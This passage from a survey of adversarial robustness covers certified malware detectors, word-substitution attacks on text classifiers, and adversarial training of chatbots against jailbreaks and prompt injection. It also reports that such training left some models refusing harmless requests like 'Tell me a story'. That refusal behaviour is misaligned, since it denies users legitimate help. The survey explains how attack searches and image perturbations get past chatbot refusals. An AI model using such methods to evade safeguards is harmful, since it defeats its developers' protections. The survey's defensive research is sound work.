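Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv using two collections of Windows files. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public archive with benign files from a Windows 7 machine. VTFeed is a sample of the files people sent to VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020.

| Collection | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
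| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

Certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at an edit distance of 128, even with 99.5% of the bytes deleted. Huang and colleagues suggest that a detector can work from one byte in 200 because some signals, such as the frequency of each byte value, survive deletion and others occur more than once in a file. They also acknowledge that the task may be easy on these collections. The benign files in Sleipnir2 come from a single machine, which may make them easy to tell from malware, and accuracy fell much faster on VTFeed. The VTFeed results are probably the better guide to practice.

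RS-Del also allows a higher chance of error from sampling, up to 5% per certificate, compared with 0.1% for the ImageNet certificates of Cohen and colleagues. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test files at 95% deletion took about 17 seconds per file with unoptimised code.

Better detectors could hardly increase these radii. Even if a detector labeled every fragment correctly, μ would be 1 and the largest radius would be log 0.5 / log p, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p). At 99.5% deletion, this limit is 138, one more than the median radius in the experiment. A larger radius requires more deletion or a different voting rule.

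Huang and colleagues tried a rule that favours the malicious class: the smoothed detector calls a file malicious if at least 5% of the votes are malicious. An attacker then has to overturn nearly all the malicious votes. They made the base detector stricter to hold false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign files. This trade-off suits a malware detector, since hardly anyone wants to get a benign file flagged.

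### Edits that leave a program working

These radii can be compared with the sizes of real edits. Huang and colleagues ran published attacks on an ordinary MalConv and on RS-Del with 97% deletion. The last four columns give the share of initially detected malware that evaded detection in at least one of five attempts.

| Edit | Median edit distance | Ordinary, Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, Sleipnir2 | Ordinary, VTFeed | RS-Del, VTFeed |
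|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that do not affect behaviour | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Unused DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code moved to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Unused space and overlay | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| Sections from benign programs appended | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the two header edits are smaller than the 137-byte radius, and they barely worked against the undefended detector. The three edits that did work are more than a hundred times larger than the radius, so smoothing gave no guarantee against them. In two of the six comparisons, the smoothed detector did worse than the undefended one.

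One of the apparent improvements is also doubtful. An attack that appended benign sections and targeted RS-Del directly evaded it on 54.1% of the Sleipnir2 files, while files made to fool the ordinary MalConv evaded RS-Del 99.6% of the time. An attacker who can query RS-Del could use those files too, so the direct attack's lower rate reflects a poor search.

Raising the deletion rate can't extend RS-Del's guarantee to edits of this size, because almost none of the program would be left to classify. To certify 17.2 KB with a majority vote, RS-Del would have to keep about one byte in 25,000, or about 40 bytes of a one-megabyte program. To certify 2.1 MB, it would have to keep less than one byte of that program on average.

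Huang and colleagues defend small radii by comparing them with the rules that security companies use now. They ran a commercial set of YARA rules, which match known patterns in files, on a sample from VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most rules with an edit within the radius that RS-Del certifies for many files. They also argue that attacks made up of many small edits take longer as the edit distance grows. This gives some attackers a reason to keep edits small, but appending a large block takes little more effort than appending a small one.

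### Votes over chunks of a file

A defender can get much larger guarantees by assuming that the attacker's changes are all in one place. In *DRSM*, Saha and colleagues (2023) divide a file into fixed-size chunks, classify each chunk separately and take a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* uses the same idea and also certifies against inserted content. There are few enough chunks to classify them all, so the certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty.

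Suppose a classifier splits a million-byte file into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes and labels 70 of them "malicious" and 30 "benign". An attacker who overwrites a single block of 20,000 bytes can touch at most three chunks, so the vote is still at least 67 to 33. The majority label cannot change if the attacker touches 19 chunks or fewer, which covers any single block of up to 180,000 bytes. But changing one byte in each of 20 chunks could tie the vote at 50 to 50, so the guarantee no longer applies.

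RS-Del does the reverse, covering those 20 scattered bytes but not a block of 20,000. Huang and colleagues, who proposed it as an alternative, object that few studies of malware evasion limit the attacker to one block and that many published attacks exceed that limit. The objection is fair, because several attacks in the table, such as the one that moves pieces of code, spread their changes across a file. Huang and colleagues also note that *DRSM* pads or trims every file to a fixed length. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also uses a smoothed classifier. Researchers have not agreed on which set of edits to certify.

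### Additions of any size

Appending content is one of the easiest ways to change a program, and a detector can resist it however much is added. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) propose networks whose weights cannot be negative. In the simplest case the malware score is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ records whether feature i is present and every wᵢ is zero or more. Adding a feature therefore never lowers the score, which makes the score a monotonic function of the features.

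A network like MalConv can have a similar property. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, and appending whole new blocks cannot weaken the responses to the existing bytes. If no later layer can turn a stronger response into a lower malware score, appending any number of blocks cannot lower the file's score.

According to Huang and colleagues, Incer and colleagues (2018) built a monotonic detector from handwritten yes-or-no features and required that the malware score never fall when a selected feature changed from no to yes.

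Monotonic detectors lose accuracy because they cannot use evidence that a program is benign. In the earlier example of a four-feature Android detector, sending text messages had a weight of 0.5 and containing a certain web address had a weight of −0.6. Suppose a malicious app only sends text messages, and a benign messaging app sends them and also contains the address. The original detector scores them 0.5 and −0.1 and classifies both correctly. Under a monotonic rule, the benign app must score at least as high as the malicious one, because it has the same features and one more. Any threshold therefore either flags the benign app or misses the malicious one. The loss depends on how often benign programs contain everything that malicious ones do.

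The guarantee also covers only additions. Hiding features, as DroidBreaker does, can still lower a monotonic score, and so can rewriting or moving instructions if the detector reads bytes. Fleshman and colleagues extended the idea to images, where they report better resistance to adversarial examples that the model classifies with high confidence. The argument is much stronger for software, because images have no obvious equivalent of adding content without removing any.

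### A correct proof over the wrong set

Certificates have a further limit in deployed systems, even if the attacker keeps to the certified edits. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) points out that a certificate shows only that nearby inputs get the same label, not that the label is right or that the input is clean. A detector that calls every file benign could certify every file at any radius. If an attacker appends 2.1 MB to a malicious file and the smoothed detector calls the modified file benign, RS-Del can certify that wrong label, and the certificate guarantees that another small edit will not change it.

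Certified accuracy excludes these cases because the test data come with correct labels, but a mail server has no correct label for a new attachment. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate concerns stability, and say that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

A certificate can help an attacker by showing that no change within the certified radius will succeed, so a search can skip those changes. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certified radii.

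An l_2 certificate protects much less against an attacker who uses the l_∞ norm. A certified l_2 radius of R guarantees an l_∞ radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, an l_2 radius of 0.64 becomes an l_∞ radius of 0.0116, or about 3/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255. To cover the 8/255 box with σ = 0.5, at least 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to get the winning label. Rotations and shifts usually fall outside both the l_2 and l_∞ balls. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* warned in 2018 about changes that fall outside a verified ball.

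A certified set can also be too large. The files within an edit distance of 137 from a malicious file include many that crash and some that are no longer malicious. Huang and colleagues consider this harmless because it only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. They are mostly right about malware, since flagging a broken virus does little damage. For images this is more serious, because a certified digit classifier may give the same answer after the digit has changed into another. In both cases, including unnecessary inputs also makes the guarantee harder to prove.

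Leaving out edits that an attacker can make is the greater danger. A certificate for 137 bytes would have ruled out the 13-byte attack on Magika, but the attacker could have switched to a much larger edit with almost no extra effort.

Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates will become "security theater" if companies mistake them for complete protection and neglect other defences. They accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, and object mainly to how researchers present it. A company that knew its detector was safe against edits of up to 137 bytes, but no larger, could still use that fact when deciding which other checks to keep.

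Some researchers have tried to certify sets of changes that are closer to those attackers make. Yizheng Chen and colleagues sought guarantees for PDF detectors when an attacker inserts or deletes whole branches of a document's object structure. The limit is then on the number of these operations, and one inserted branch can hold any number of bytes. RS-Del can likewise delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. With 99.5% deletion, its median certified radius on Sleipnir2 was 137 instructions, each of which may be several bytes long, and its accuracy on unaltered files was 96.8%. The defender still has to decide how many instructions or branches an attacker would change, because that number can't be derived from a proof about the detector.

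## Text and language models as a second discrete case

A sentence, like a program, is a sequence of discrete symbols, and changing one symbol can reverse the sentence's meaning. Researchers can run an altered program to see whether it still works, but they have to ask people whether an altered sentence still means the same thing.

### Tokens, embeddings and the word "not"

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. It then replaces each token with an embedding, as MalConv does with bytes. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so synonyms can be close together, but so can opposites such as "good" and "bad", because they fit into many of the same sentences.

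Take the review "The film is good":

| New version | Words inserted or replaced | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is good | 1 | Same |
| The film is not good | 1 | Reversed |
| I enjoyed this movie | 4 | Much the same |

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that text has no clear equivalent of an invisible change, since a reader can always tell two different strings apart. It lists four conditions that an attacker may have to meet: keep the meaning, keep the grammar, stay close to the original characters, and avoid looking altered. Which ones apply depends on the attack. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, for example, but someone sharing an illegal copy of a document can let it look altered. A change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a text that a classifier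 has to identify as modern or Shakespearean English.

### Misspellings, synonyms and a certificate

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the norm ball. Some allow a few misspellings, which readers can correct. Others let the attacker replace words with near neighbours in an embedding space trained to keep antonyms apart, often with a limit on how many words can change. A further check compares embeddings of the whole sentence before and after the change. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the sentence freely and rely on the paraphrasing system to preserve the meaning.

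Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word xᵢ a set S(x, i) that contains the word itself and at most eight neighbours. The attacker may replace any number of words at once:

B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every i }.

The set of allowed versions of a text resembles an l_∞ ball, because every word can change a little, independently of the others. The median film review in the data had 10^31 allowed versions.

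Each substitute must be a neighbour of the original word, not of another substitute, because a chain of neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single group, which included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

For the proof, Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, starting from the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed substitutes. Suppose "good" is (0.8, 0.2), "great" is (0.9, 0.4) and "fine" is (0.6, 0.3), and the score is the first number minus the second. The lowest score among these words is 0.3, for "fine". But the box also contains (0.6, 0.4), which is not the embedding of any word and scores 0.2, so the proof has to allow for a lower score than any real substitution produces. Jia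 and colleagues trained their networks to lower the worst-case loss computed from the boxes, and let them learn embeddings that fit the boxes more tightly.

The table gives results for a convolutional network that labels film reviews positive or negative, and for a simpler model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack evolves a population of altered texts and keeps the most damaging. "Random substitutions" means that the training data included four randomly altered copies of each text.

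| Task | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | Random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Sentence pairs | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Random substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Sentence pairs | Certified | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The certified review network's true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. The network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

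Random changes are a poor test of robustness for text, as they are for images. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) found that about 91% of the neighbourhoods it tested resisted random substitutions more than 90% of the time, although almost all of them contained adversarial examples. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) adapted randomised smoothing to text by substituting words at random. Their method also works for larger networks such as BERT, a widely used language model. Both papers' certificates cover only word substitutions, not attacks that rephrase the whole sentence.

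### Asking people about the altered sentences

These certificates, and the attacks they defend against, assume that the substitutions don't change the correct answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the synonym attack TextFooler, asked people to compare altered sentences with the originals and reported average similarity scores of 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 on two datasets. Morris and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the evolutionary attack on which Jia and colleagues based their substitution sets averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues suspect that people call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

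Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people, on average, roughly agreed that the meaning had survived. They required more similarity between swapped words and between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The same classifiers can thus look fragile or fairly robust, depending on where a researcher sets the similarity threshold. The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for its own attack than for the evolutionary attack, but under equal limits the evolutionary search did slightly better, though it needed far more queries.

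A later, larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the originals.

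The number of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people gave the expected label, although larger changes made the text less clear and more suspicious. Capping the number of changed words, the closest equivalent in text to an l_0 budget, was therefore a poor way to keep the label fixed. The study covered only reviews of up to 50 words, and longer texts might behave differently.

Other evaluations were harsher. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human ratings of single substitutions with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a contest in which human scorers judged that only 11% of one team's adversarial texts kept their meaning; one that did not had changed a professional athlete into a professional maid.

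The low ratings also weaken the certificate of Jia and colleagues, who prevented an attacker from replacing the same word repeatedly. This restriction should reduce drift, but the certified sets probably still contain reviews whose correct label has changed, a problem that certified digit classifiers also have.

### Norm balls around embeddings

Chatbots pose a different problem because they output text rather than a label. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. An attacker might add a string of tokens to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, so finding an effective one can take a long search. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for language models, ran such searches during training. One attack took 2,565 forward passes through the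 model.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search from the tokens to their embeddings, where PGD works much as it does on pixels. The allowed set is

T(x) = { δ : ‖δᵢ‖_p ≤ ε for every token i },

which puts a small ball around each token's embedding. They used the l_2 norm, with ε between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, and ten gradient steps.

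Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer. The attack looks for the δ in T(x) that makes ŷ most likely. The defender then adjusts the parameters to minimise

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. Without the third, the model may learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary conversations and instead compares the model with its original version, to keep it from drifting too far.

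Perturbing embeddings brings back continuous coordinates, usable gradients and projection that takes little compute. But most of the points in these balls match no text, just as many feature vectors match no program. A request with an added string is outside the set because it has more tokens than x. Resistance to perturbed embeddings is not guaranteed to carry over to text, and training on low-compute text attacks had given classifiers only limited protection against realistic ones. So Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on real text attacks.

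Training on perturbed embeddings considerably raised the average robustness to text attacks of five open models with two to seven billion parameters, although one attack still often succeeded against two of them. That attack succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against the same kind of model trained on perturbed embeddings. No attack succeeded against one small model trained with CAPO. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the perturbations were needed for the gain.

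The tests used only 40 harmful requests. If these were a random sample, no successes in 40 would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would produce with four data points.

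Each attack in CAPO took about 130 times fewer passes through the model than in R2D2. CAPO's whole training run took 299 times fewer, partly because it was shorter and used smaller batches.

The models lost some accuracy on general knowledge tests, but a worse problem, which those tests missed, was that they refused harmless requests. The standard versions of the tests leave out chat formatting, so a model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can still score well. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the user asked politely, apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands. Models trained on perturbed embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests, but their refusals also depended on phrasing.

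Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. If the model is g(f(x)), where f turns the text into internal activations and g turns those activations into an answer, the simulated attacker perturbs f(x) instead of the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD with an l_2 limit on the perturbation. Only the defender can change the activations directly, so the norm limit again describes a training method and not a real attacker.

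### Later tests of the shortcut

Research has since partly returned to text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT improved on embedding attacks by adding some text attacks, with a similar running time. The paper also cites Fu and colleagues, who found that training on added strings protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length. If this holds widely, defenders could train on short strings, which are easier to search.

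*SecPO* (2026) reports the least favourable result. It studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. After training on a fixed set of text attacks, 1.8% of attacks succeeded. After training with perturbed embeddings, in six versions, between 2.2% and 7.0% succeeded, so the extra computation did not reduce successful attacks. The test covered one model with eight billion parameters and one training objective, and it perturbed ten added positions instead of the request's own tokens. The result is a reason to doubt that the earlier gains carry over to prompt injection, but it does not refute them for jailbreaks.

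*SecPO* then trained against newly computed text attacks. After about 30 training steps, its search rarely found an effective injection. This result is weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods, because the same kind of search produced the training examples.

Embedding attacks may still be useful for testing. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) considers them as a quick way to predict how well a model will withstand real attacks, though it acknowledges that most attackers can submit only text.

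### Pictures as input

Many language models now accept images, which again give the attacker continuous inputs. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks that tried to make the open models of the time produce specific offensive words.

Two leading text attacks mostly failed to make chatbots produce toxic output. Even with 30 tokens to choose, the better one succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, for which they had already found a working input by brute force. The better attack solved 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

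With images, ordinary PGD succeeded every time against all the models tested. The average l_2 size of the change ranged from 0.86 to 3.91 across models. The attack had no meaningful limit on that size, which was reported only to show how easy the attack was. A user attacking a chatbot can upload any image, so a norm ball around a starting image doesn't describe a real restriction. A norm ball makes more sense when a third party wants an honest user to pass on a doctored image without noticing.

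These were small research models from 2023, so the success rates cannot be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would work as well as image attacks. This looks right, since in 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues cited text attacks that succeeded almost every time against widely used models.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made adversarial robustness harder to study at every stage. The 2026 conference version of their paper has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

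The problem is harder to define for language models, partly because they don't need a norm ball, which is meant to keep the correct answer fixed as an image changes. A rule such as "never explain how to build a weapon" applies to every input, so attackers can write whatever they like instead of staying close to a starting point. Some threat models even let them retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer. For example, a model that repeats harmful text on request has technically failed, even though the attacker already had the text.

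Strong attacks are harder to compute for language models than for image classifiers because gradients are a poor guide to which changes in the text will work, and because the usual objective, getting the model to begin its answer with agreement, is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal. Skilled people still find better attacks than automatic searches do. A defender who can't compute strong attacks has to train on published ones instead. Rando and colleagues class training in the model's internal space as an ad hoc defence because it gives no measurable guarantee.

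Evaluation usually depends on a second language model that judges whether an answer is harmful. The judge makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge will score well even where both are wrong. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

The paper discusses several opposing views. One is that the field has simply moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that preventing a few kinds of output, whatever the input, is easier than classifying every picture correctly. Developers can also surround a model with filters, and newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that users can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, and that making failures rarer for typical inputs is different from withstanding the worst-case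 input.

The case is strongest for jailbreaks. With prompt injection, the space of possible attacks is just as large, but a tester can often check directly whether the model sent an email it should not have. The experiments on synonyms support the general complaint. Even for film reviews, with only two labels and a short list of allowed words, changing the similarity threshold shifted the attack's success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

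Rando and colleagues recommend that papers aiming at scientific understanding return to narrow, formal problems, and they suggest fixed-length additions and bounded sentence edits as examples. Jia and colleagues' substitution sets and Fu and colleagues' question about string length are both problems of this kind. Researchers can make exact, checkable claims about them, but a jailbreaker has no reason to stay within either limit.
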